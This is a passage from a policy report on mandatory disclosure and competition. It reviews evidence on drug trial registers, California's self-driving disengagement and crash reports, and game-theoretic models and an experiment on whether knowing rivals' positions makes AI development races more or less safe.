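Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time for the same biological reason, without either company learning from the other. To check this, Krieger looked only at projects in their first 18 months of phase 2, when most had not finished a trial, and found effects of similar size. Independent failures are therefore unlikely to explain most of the response.

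The study measures the effect of news about rivals' failures, not the effect of the 2007 Act. Companies announced failures in press releases and financial filings as well as on the register, and the data start ten years before the Act. Krieger roughly estimates that learning from rivals' failures saved 1,683 quarters of phase 2 work and redirected more than $2 billion, but he cannot tell whether the companies were right to stop.

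### The effect of the 2007 Act

Hsu and colleagues tested the law's effect using 6,537 projects at 1,056 companies from 2002 to 2012. After allowing for differences between projects and companies, they found that the chance of a company suspending a project in a given year was 4.7 percentage points higher after the Act. The average over the whole period was 11 per cent. However, the financial crisis began at almost the same time as the Act and could explain some of the increase.

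The better estimate relies on a policy that medical journals adopted in 2004 of publishing only registered trials. University researchers need to publish, so they began disclosing their work before the Act. The Act should therefore have added less information about diseases that universities studied heavily than about diseases where companies ran nearly all the trials. Where the companies' share of projects was 20 percentage points higher, the suspension rate rose by about half a percentage point more, or 4.9 per cent of the average rate. Companies also started 6.5 per cent fewer phase 2 and 3 projects.

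These effects are much smaller than the simple before-and-after difference, and easier to attribute to disclosure. Hsu and colleagues think companies learned mainly from the details of failed trials. Before the Act, a company was less likely to suspend a project after rivals working on the same disease had suspended theirs. Afterwards that relationship weakened or reversed, mainly among companies whose own drugs had made little recent progress. The 2007 Act complicates this explanation because it did not require companies to post results for drugs that never won approval. Some of the learning must have come from results posted voluntarily or from other sources.

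### Letting a rival go first

Companies can also respond before any result appears. Suppose two companies are developing drugs with the same mechanism, so that either both work or neither does, and the market has room for both. A trial costs $40 million and has an even chance of showing that the drug works, in which case the drug is worth $100 million. Running the trial now has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 40 = $10 million.

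A company that waits for its rival's result spends the $40 million only if the rival succeeds. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (100 − 40) = $30 million, or $27 million if the delay reduces that value by a tenth. If the rival could keep its result secret, waiting would only reduce the project's expected value from $10 million to $9 million. Disclosure therefore gives each company a reason to let the other go first, and if both wait, neither learns anything.

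Cunningham and colleagues looked for this behaviour after the Final Rule took effect in 2017. The share of failed or inconclusive phase 2 trials with results reported within two years rose from 60 to 75 per cent, so companies had more results to wait for. The median phase 2 trial lengthened from about 700 days to about 900. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

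These are before-and-after comparisons, and part of the slowdown began in 2015 and 2016. Companies may have been preparing for the rule, which the government announced in 2014, or something else may have been slowing trials. Two other findings make it more plausible that companies were waiting. Trials run by universities and other non-commercial sponsors also reported many more results after 2017 but slowed much less. Companies also took longer to complete trials when many trials of related drugs had finished without reporting results, a pattern that appeared only after the rule.

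Slower trials may also let a company keep its own results secret for longer, because the one-year disclosure deadline runs from the trial's completion. Krieger thought companies would rarely wait for rivals, because each month of delay uses up patent protection. But his data end before the Final Rule, and waiting became more attractive once companies could expect to see most failures.

### Holding results back

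Many companies missed the deadline. Capkun and Wang, in *Why Pharma Firms Withhold Trial Results Despite Regulation*, cite an estimate that as many as 83 per cent of trials had no public results within a year of ending. The government imposed no fines in the first seven years, so posting was effectively voluntary. Many of the companies that met the deadline posted just before day 365, perhaps to keep their head start as long as they could.

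In *Do firms respond to peer disclosures?*, Capkun, Lou and colleagues (2023) studied whether a company's decision to post trial results depended on what its rivals had posted. In a sample of 4,794 observations from 2008 to 2014, companies were less likely to post results when more rivals had posted results of closely related trials. The relationship was stronger where more trials were competing and weaker when the company was further ahead. An earlier version of the paper, with 5,035 trials, found that companies that did post were also more likely to post late.

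This may seem surprising, since companies have little reason to hide a result that everyone already knows. Capkun and Wang suggest that companies disclose partly to help investors value their work. Once rivals have explained the field, a company gains less from adding its own results but still gives away information. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, also found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to disclose results, and attributed this to their wanting to keep knowledge from rivals.

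Capkun and colleagues also found that companies were more likely to abandon trials after more rivals had posted related results. This agrees with Krieger's finding, but both findings concern how companies respond when news arrives. Because companies could choose whether to comply, the study shows how they behaved under a weak mandate, but not how much they would have disclosed without one.

### Fewer dead ends and fewer attempts

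When a drug fails, disclosure can save other companies the cost of repeating the work and spare patients an ineffective or harmful treatment. How much rivals can learn about safety depends on why the drug caused harm. Krieger cites a review of 142 AstraZeneca projects in which about half of the safety failures in clinical trials came from the drug's action on its intended target, which would concern rivals aiming at the same target. The other half came from unintended effects, which a different molecule might avoid.

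But a failed trial can also be misleading. Duplicate trials are wasteful if the first result is right, but they can catch a mistaken one. Suppose a mechanism works, but each trial has a 20 per cent chance of missing the effect. If three companies run independent trials whatever the others find, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If two of them wait for the first result and give up when it is negative, the industry abandons a useful treatment 20 per cent of the time.

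Hsu and colleagues tried to measure both sides. They found that approved drugs whose development began after the 2007 Act had about 49 per cent fewer reports of serious harm each year. That difference seems too large for disclosure alone to explain. The comparison does not adjust for how many patients took each drug, and any drug that started after 2007 and won approval by 2017 was developed unusually quickly.

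The researchers also compared diseases among the world's 20 leading causes of lost health. Between 2000 and 2016, the burden of disease rose by 4.2 per cent where growth in drug projects slowed most and fell by 8.3 per cent where it slowed less. They calculate that if the first group had matched this decline, 7.6 million years of healthy life would have been saved. However, a project dropped after 2007 would have had little time to affect health by 2016. They draw no conclusion about the overall effect, and the evidence does not support one.

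Drug companies both disclose their own research and learn from their competitors' disclosures, which makes it hard to isolate how disclosing affects the incentive to innovate. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, come closer to isolating this effect by studying European rules that make companies above a certain size publish full accounts. The size limit varies by country, so the rules cover a larger share of an industry's firms in some countries than in others. To separate the effect of the rules from differences in firm size, they apply each country's limits to a standard mix of firm sizes for each industry.

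Requiring another 10 per cent of an industry's firms to report was associated with a 5 per cent fall in the share of firms that innovated (from 40 to 38 per cent, for example). Total spending on innovation did not fall, because larger firms spent more. The likely reason is that larger firms can learn from a small competitor's accounts which niches are profitable. After Germany began to enforce its reporting rules in 2007, firms that had a local niche almost to themselves took out fewer patents.

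The study covers financial accounts, which reveal much less about research than a trial protocol. Some of the shift towards large firms may also reflect the rules themselves, since the largest firms had to report everywhere. Still, the results make it doubtful that a mandate affects all innovators equally. Hsu and colleagues found that suspensions rose more at drug companies short of money, although they think this was because those companies had more need to learn from others.

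### Towards a path or away from it

A published price mostly gives rivals a reason to move their own prices in the same direction, whereas a published trial result can encourage one company to start a trial and discourage another. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how a company's chance of starting a phase 2 trial in a given month changed when other companies reported more phase 2 successes or failures.

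| What other companies reported | Drug shares their mechanism | Drug treats the same kind of disease |
|---|---|---|
| More successes | Up 1.65 points | Down 1.08 points |
| More failures | Down 1.17 points | Up 1.86 points |

Each figure is the effect, in percentage points, of a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of reports. The average chance of starting a trial was about 1 per cent a month, so the estimates show the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. A success encourages companies with the same mechanism and discourages those that expect to compete for the same patients, and a failure does the reverse. A company that shares both the mechanism and the disease is subject to both effects. Krieger's results suggest that after a failure, the news about the mechanism usually matters more than the prospect of less competition.

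Rivals may learn most from the riskiest projects. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, found that novel drug candidates were more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs. The company testing a novel drug pays for the trial, but its rivals get part of the benefit.

The chance to learn from rivals' results can also draw companies into a crowded field. In Krieger's data, projects with many rivals using the same mechanism were about 24 per cent more likely to end in any given quarter, which suggests that companies had started weaker projects because they expected rivals' results to show them when to stop. He warns that this can leave an industry's research with too little variety, and suggests subsidising projects that try a different approach.

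## Self-driving cars in California: safety reports read as a league table

Companies that tested self-driving cars in California between 2014 and 2026 had to report how many times the car or its safety driver had to switch the automated driving off. These reports are closer to an AI developer's safety disclosures than drug trial registers are, since the registers mainly show whether a product works. Journalists divided the miles driven by that number and ranked the companies. Some companies advertised their own results, although the regulator said the figures were not meant for comparing companies.

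### What counted as a disengagement

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed tests on public roads with a safety driver since 2014 and without one since 2018. Every company with a testing permit had to report its disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as the automated driving switching off because a failure in the technology was detected, or because safety required the driver to take control at once. By 1 January, each company had to list its disengagements for the year to 30 November, with the type of road, the cause and who or what had started each one. It also had to report how many miles each car had driven itself each month.

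Only tests on California's public roads counted. Companies left out simulations, test tracks, other states and any commercial service the DMV had already licensed.

The phrase about safety left a lot to each company's judgement. A driver might take the wheel because a cyclist is wobbling near the kerb, even though the car might have left enough room anyway. One company could report this as a disengagement and another could reasonably leave it out. The DMV's own *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine ones, which is broader than the regulation's wording.

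The DMV was stricter about whether companies filed at all. In February 2020 it revoked the permits of two companies that had sent no report.

### How Baidu came first

The reports for 2019 covered dozens of companies, but Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, drove 79 per cent of the miles. The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* (2020) lists the figures for each company.

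| Company | Miles driven, 2019 | Disengagements, 2019 | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 206 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 11,017 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| AutoX | 32,054 | 3 | 191 | 10,685 |
| Pony.ai | 174,845 | 27 | 1,022 | 6,476 |
| Zoox | 67,015 | 42 | 1,923 | 1,596 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 1.1 | 118 |
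| Toyota Research Institute | 1,817 | 2,947 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

TechNode's *Baidu tops California's new self-driving report* (2020) gave first place to Baidu, a Chinese search company with four test cars in the state. Yicai Global's *Four Chinese Self-Driving Firms Make California DMV Top 10 for Autonomy* called the list a "leaderboard". A year earlier, the South China Morning Post had used the same measure to report that Chinese companies were catching up with American ones.

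Baidu's lead was based on six disengagements. If Baidu's cars had disengaged at Waymo's rate, they would have had about eight disengagements over the same distance, and they would have had six or fewer about 29 per cent of the time by chance alone. One more disengagement would have cut AutoX's average from 10,685 miles per disengagement to 8,014.

The differences at the other end of the table are too large to be due to luck, but hard to explain by the quality of the cars. Baidu's figure is about 29,000 times Toyota's. The two companies were probably testing different things, counting differently, or both.

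### Companies that quoted the number and rejected it

Waymo (2019) wrote on its blog that its disengagement rate had halved in a year, and that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling varied situations. In February 2020, after Baidu had overtaken it on this measure, Waymo wrote on Twitter that the measure gave no relevant insight into its technology and did not distinguish that technology from its rivals'.

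Waymo probably had other reasons besides losing first place. It had already said when it published its 2017 figures that the annual reports no longer represented its testing as a whole. By 2020 most of its large-scale driving took place around Phoenix, Arizona, where it carried paying passengers, and it used California mainly to develop new versions.

Cruise did the reverse. In January 2020 its founder, Kyle Vogt, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, Claims Journal (2020) reported. A year later, Cruise announced that it had averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020 and more than 60,000 in the second half of the year, according to The Robot Report (2021).

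A company can have good reason to quote a measure it thinks is poor, because ignoring a good result would leave the publicity to its rivals. Few people could buy or ride in these cars, so the ranking mattered mainly to investors, officials and the press, who had no other standard measure.

### Better numbers from easier roads

The companies' main objection was that the figure depended on where they drove. Suppose a company's cars disengage once every 5,000 miles in a city and once every 50,000 miles on a freeway. If they drive 50,000 miles in each setting, the company has 11 disengagements, or about 9,100 miles per disengagement. If they drive 10,000 city miles and 90,000 freeway miles instead, it can expect 3.8 disengagements, or about 26,300 miles per disengagement. The figure almost triples with no change to the cars, and the company learns less about the streets where they have the most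 trouble.

In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith said a company that wanted to look good could drive easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing elsewhere. Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, worried that the safety statistic might put pressure on safety drivers as they decided what to do. If that made a driver slower to take over, collecting the statistic would make the tests more dangerous.

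Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving cars, told Claims Journal that some of these complaints were valid but others seemed disingenuous. The rules required companies to explain what had caused each disengagement, and he thought their explanations were inadequate. Fuller explanations would have helped readers tell whether a disengagement was due to a hard test or a badly performing car.

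No study appears to isolate the effect of the reports on how companies tested. California's reporting requirement began when testing became legal there, so there is no earlier period to compare. States without the requirement did not collect comparable figures. Claims Journal says that Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they required no disclosure, but it gives no evidence to separate this effect from those of the states' weather, roads and other rules. Aurora cut its automated miles in California from 32,858 to 13,429 in 2019 and ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day, but it may well have done so for engineering reasons. A convincing study would need companies' internal records for the same software in California and elsewhere.

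### Waymo's suit

Rivals could learn something about each other's progress from the annual reports. They could see how many miles a competitor's cars had driven each month, though the figures were between three and 15 months old when the DMV released them. They could also see the broad causes of disengagements. In 2017 Waymo attributed 19 of its 63 disengagements to unwanted manoeuvres and 16 to errors in perception, according to The Robot Report. A rival could learn from this where Waymo was having trouble, but not how it was solving the problem.

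Companies revealed much more in their applications for commercial permits. Waymo filed one in early 2021 and marked parts of it confidential. That October, an unidentified requester asked the DMV for the file under the state's public records law. The DMV let Waymo black out what it considered trade secrets, and the released version hid even some of the DMV's own questions, Government Technology reported. When the requester objected, Waymo withdrew some of the redactions. The DMV then told Waymo that the agency would have to release everything unless a court blocked the release, and Waymo sued in January 2022.

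Waymo argued that the file showed how its cars carried out basic driving tasks and worked with its support staff, and that releasing it would give competitors design and operating details that had taken years to develop. In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Judge Shelleyanne Chang of the Sacramento County Superior Court granted a preliminary injunction blocking the release while the case continued. She thought Waymo was very likely to win, and saw no urgent need for the information that would outweigh the harm to the company.

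The DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared in court. The ruling shows that a detailed claim of trade secrecy can succeed when unchallenged, but it is weak evidence of what a court would decide if someone showed that the hidden passages mattered to public safety.

The secret material included Waymo's emergency protocols, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*. Other companies might have used these to improve their own protocols. They could learn much less about safety from Waymo's disengagement rate, which was public. AI safety laws also let companies redact trade secrets, so the same trade-off will arise there.

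### Federal crash reports

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has ordered companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars or driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person watches the road. Crashes are harder for companies to leave out by defining the term narrowly.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was built for, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that researchers need the description to understand how a crash happened. If a company's cars hit several parked trailers in spring and none after a June update, the software versions in its reports would help a researcher judge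 whether the update had fixed the fault, but they would also show competitors how often the company updates its software.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It dropped the one-day deadline for the most urgent reports (Mayer Brown, 2025), and the first of the matching reports to California is now due in five days. Companies no longer have to report a crash involving a driver-assistance car just because the car needs towing. They must still report it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the car hits a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*.

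Crash totals can produce a misleading ranking too. Companies reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. At that mileage, Waymo would have more crashes than a company with a few test cars even if Waymo's cars were much safer. A fair comparison needs at least the miles driven, the kind of road and the severity of each crash.

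### What replaced the disengagement reports

California abolished disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. The DMV had come to agree with the industry that the reports gave little meaningful information about safety, because drivers often took over for routine reasons. The reports also left out a growing share of the driving, since commercial services were exempt. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* and its companion rules for commercial services require other reports instead.

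| Report | What companies must report | Which driving it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system driving reliably | Tests with a safety driver, and commercial cars that rely on a human as backup |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Driverless tests and commercial services |
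| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Tests only |
| Miles driven | Distance on public roads | Tests and commercial services |
| Crashes | The full content of the federal crash report | Tests and commercial services |

Companies must report a system failure regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened next. Presumably the DMV wanted to stop them from omitting takeovers that ended harmlessly in simulation. Companies still have to decide whether a malfunction caused a takeover, so they keep some of their old discretion.

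Hard braking leaves less room for interpretation, because the car's instruments can measure it. But a company could reduce its count of hard-braking events by testing on slower streets, or by programming its cars to brake just below the threshold when they should brake harder. The DMV narrowed its original definition after companies complained that sensible braking could make a car look dangerous.

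The immobilisation reports cover a problem the DMV had previously heard about only from news stories and social media. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call left them on hold for 53 minutes.

Monthly reports began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly ones were due by 30 September. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the companies, gives these dates but does not mention publishing the reports. If the DMV keeps them private, it will prevent another crude ranking but make it harder for outsiders to check its supervision and for the companies to see whether their rivals are being careful.

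### Competition more than common practice

The disengagement reports encouraged companies to compete for better-looking rates, at least in their publicity. It is unknown whether this changed how they tested. There is little sign that the reports produced common safety practice, since each company kept its own policy on when a driver should take over, and rivals could not learn from a low rate which precautions to copy.

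A large change in one company's disengagement rate could still be a sign of progress if the company tested on the same roads and counted disengagements the same way. Campaigners could also use the figures without ranking companies. Consumer Watchdog's *California Robot Car Disengagement Reports Show Technology Not Ready for Safe Deployment* cited Waymo's 124 failures in 635,868 miles as evidence that cars still needed a human at the wheel.

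The DMV is now trying to establish common practices through its permits. A company that wants to test without a driver must describe its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars do not pose an unreasonable risk. The description must cover topics the DMV took from industry best practice, such as cybersecurity, remote assistance and incident response. Outside experts may review it but must keep it confidential. Companies therefore have to address the same risks without showing each other their solutions. However, they can meet the requirement in different ways, and the rule is too new to judge.

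Cruise's history suggests that a regulator's power over permits can matter more than a company's ranking. Cruise ranked third in 2019 and advertised a much better figure a year later. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors announced in 2024 that it would stop funding the company.

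## What models and an experiment say about knowing a rival's position in an AI race

Nobody knows whether California's disengagement reports made self-driving companies more or less careful. Theorists have studied a similar question about AI by modeling a race in which developers compete to build a powerful system first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Later models give different results, mainly because their assumptions differ about luck, timing and whether rivals can respond to each other.

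### Trading safety for speed

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. The team gets 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. The spread µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, teams tend to be far apart in capability, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

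Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Both teams are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins half the time. If one lowers its safety by a small amount z, its chance of winning rises by about z, the chance that its rival was ahead by less than that. Its expected payoff becomes

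(1/2 + z)(s − z) ≈ s/2 + z(s − 1/2).

A team gains by cutting safety if s is above 1/2 and by raising it if s is below 1/2. Both teams therefore settle on s = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 1/2. The paper's general formula, s = µ/(en), also gives 1/2.

When both teams know both capabilities, the leader knows it is ahead by Δ. The laggard gets nothing if it loses, so it would give up all its precautions to win. The leader can be sure of winning only if its safety level is no higher than Δ, so it chooses Δ. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 2/3. The paper's formula for this case, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), also gives 2/3.

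Lower enmity lets the leader take more care. To overtake a leader that has safety s and is ahead by Δ, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it loses, where e is enmity. The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e. A leader that is 0.25 ahead can keep its safety at 0.25 if enmity is 1, and at 0.5 if enmity is 0.5.

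### What close rivals learn

Information raises the risk in this example because most pairs of teams are fairly close. If the leader is only 0.1 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. If it is 0.6 ahead, the risk is 40 per cent. Compared with a race with no information, full information lowers the risk only if the lead is more than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

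Developers usually know a good deal about their own capability before a disclosure law takes effect, so it is more useful to compare full information with a race in which each team knows only its own capability than with one in which teams know nothing. In that race, strong teams take more care because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams take more risk. In the two-team example, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is again 2/3.

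All the extra danger in the example therefore comes from teams learning about themselves. Also learning about each other makes the race safer if the laggard is less than half as capable as the leader and more dangerous if the gap is smaller, and these two effects happen to cancel out. For two teams, the paper's formulas give different results with other values of µ and e.

| Capability spread (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
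|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When the spread of capabilities is wide and teams know only their own capability, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak. If they know each other's capabilities, the risk is high whenever the teams are close, even if both are strong, and this happens more often than both being weak. But with a narrower spread and less enmity, publishing capabilities lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. The model therefore doesn't show that telling rivals about each other generally makes a race worse, although it is often cited for the finding that information is dangerous.

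Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examine a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If two teams with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own success, they behave as if enmity were 0.5. With a spread of 1 and full information, this reduces the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. Bova and colleagues also find that firms would rarely want to withdraw such a pledge after learning each other's capabilities.

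### Races in which luck matters

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so in a close race even a tiny cut in safety can decide the result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a very similar race between two countries. If one country is ahead by k after subtracting safety from capability, its chance of winning is

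1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, the chance is 55 per cent if m is 2, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20.

Close rivals are more careful when luck matters more, because they gain less by reducing safety. In the model, a higher m means that luck matters less. With an enmity of 1, two exactly matched countries choose a safety level of 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. They choose 0.33 when m is 6 and 0.1 when m is 20. Countries that know only their own capability respond less to changes in m, since they don't know whether the race is close.

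In the researchers' main example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, publishing both capabilities lowers the risk if m is below 6 and raises it if m is higher. But the difference does not keep growing. In a race with no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent at these settings whether or not the countries know each other's capabilities.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is more useful early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure what will work, than near the end, when a small lead may settle the race. A law that requires the same disclosures throughout could therefore help at first and do harm later. It is hard to say how decisive competition in AI is. It is highly decisive if capability follows predictably from spending more on computing, but less so if progress depends on ideas that may come from anyone.

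Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build more missiles. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that reliable information might have prevented a dangerous race. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. As a contrasting case, the researchers cite the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which publicly showed that the Soviet Union had a small lead in space and prompted the United States to speed up its own satellite programme.

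### A laggard that can move first

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a large known lead reassures the leader because the laggard cannot win. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the laggard can win. Two countries slowly learn about a technology, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, a country can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting is valuable because a country that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology with no risk of disaster.

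A country that is behind may find waiting too risky. In one example, a laggard that deploys the best version of the technology it can has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it first catches up with the leader, it can deploy something just as powerful with a 1 per cent chance. A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology has a good enough chance of winning. Otherwise the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

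Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues because they let the laggard deploy while the leader is still waiting. Their result suggests that the most dangerous thing for a developer to learn might be that it is too far behind to win safely but close enough to win by gambling. But Stafford and colleagues assume that both countries always know the state of the race, so they do not show whether hiding it would make the laggard more careful.

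### Rivals that can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety levels once, so none can offer to slow down if the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

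Suppose profits would grow by 10 percentage points a year faster if both firms raced than if both kept to the pace of safety research. Both would be better off holding back together if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year. Even then, each may race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between.

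In this model, information about capability helps the firms hold back. If a firm can develop a more capable system internally and its rival cannot see it until it is deployed, a longer delay before deployment lets the firm build a bigger lead before the rival responds. This makes restraint harder to sustain, just as a lag in detecting secret price cuts does in a market where sellers make them. Publishing internal capabilities would shorten this delay, but the firms would still need a reason to prefer restraint.

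Whether it is dangerous for developers to know each other's positions depends partly on how they can respond. If each developer makes one decision about safety and the winner takes nearly everything, learning that the race is close gives both a reason to cut corners. If developers expect to keep watching and responding to each other, the same information can help them avoid racing.

### An experiment with an imaginary AI race

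In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can see a rival's position. They paired participants recruited online to play competing technology companies. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

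The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, and reached 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if the winner had played Unsafe in every round.

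| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no difference. They separately measured players' general willingness to gamble, and it did not predict Unsafe choices either. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often.

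The prize helps explain why raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent mattered so little. If both players choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player can expect about 99 points, because the choice wins the whole prize and carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, even in the highest-risk group. The incentive resembles that of a seller who can take the whole market with a small price cut.

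The rival's previous move was the clearest predictor of a player's choice. In an analysis that allowed for the players' positions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea that people take more care when they see others take care, and less when they see others cut corners. But earlier rounds influenced both players, so the comparison cannot prove that the rival's move caused the player's choice.

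The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, players who had just chosen Unsafe were estimated to be more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed.

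The experiment's rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to choose Unsafe. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could earn more each round by choosing Unsafe, without any risk. In a real AI race, an accident at a firm that is behind could harm that firm and everyone else.

Every player could see both sides' moves, progress and accumulated risk. The experiment therefore shows how people behave with this information but not whether they would be safer without it. A better test of disclosure would hide the rival's position from half the pairs, then hide the rival's safety choices from half of each resulting group, to separate the effects of the two kinds of information. *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up from August 2026, had frontier language models play the same race and found that their policies were more extreme than people's.

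### Disclosing capability and disclosing safeguards

Most of these models concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities. In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) treats openness about safety measures and goals separately. He considers it plausibly good, whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or to give the well-being of future generations equal weight. But openness about source code, science and possibly capability could make the race closer around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that slows development or limits performance. For example, a developer with a year's lead can spend three months building a safeguard and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead may not think it can.

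Publishing source code or research methods not only reveals who is ahead but also helps the others catch up. If disclosure halved every lead in the original two-team example, the winner's average safety level would fall from 1/3 to 1/6, and the risk of disaster would rise from 67 to 83 per cent. This is a reason to worry more about disclosures that explain how a developer made progress than about those that only show how capable its system is. In Stafford and colleagues' model, however, helping a desperate laggard catch up could make the race safer.

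The benefit of disclosing safeguards depends on what each firm would do if it knew its rival was careful. The figures in the following example are one firm's profits after accident costs.

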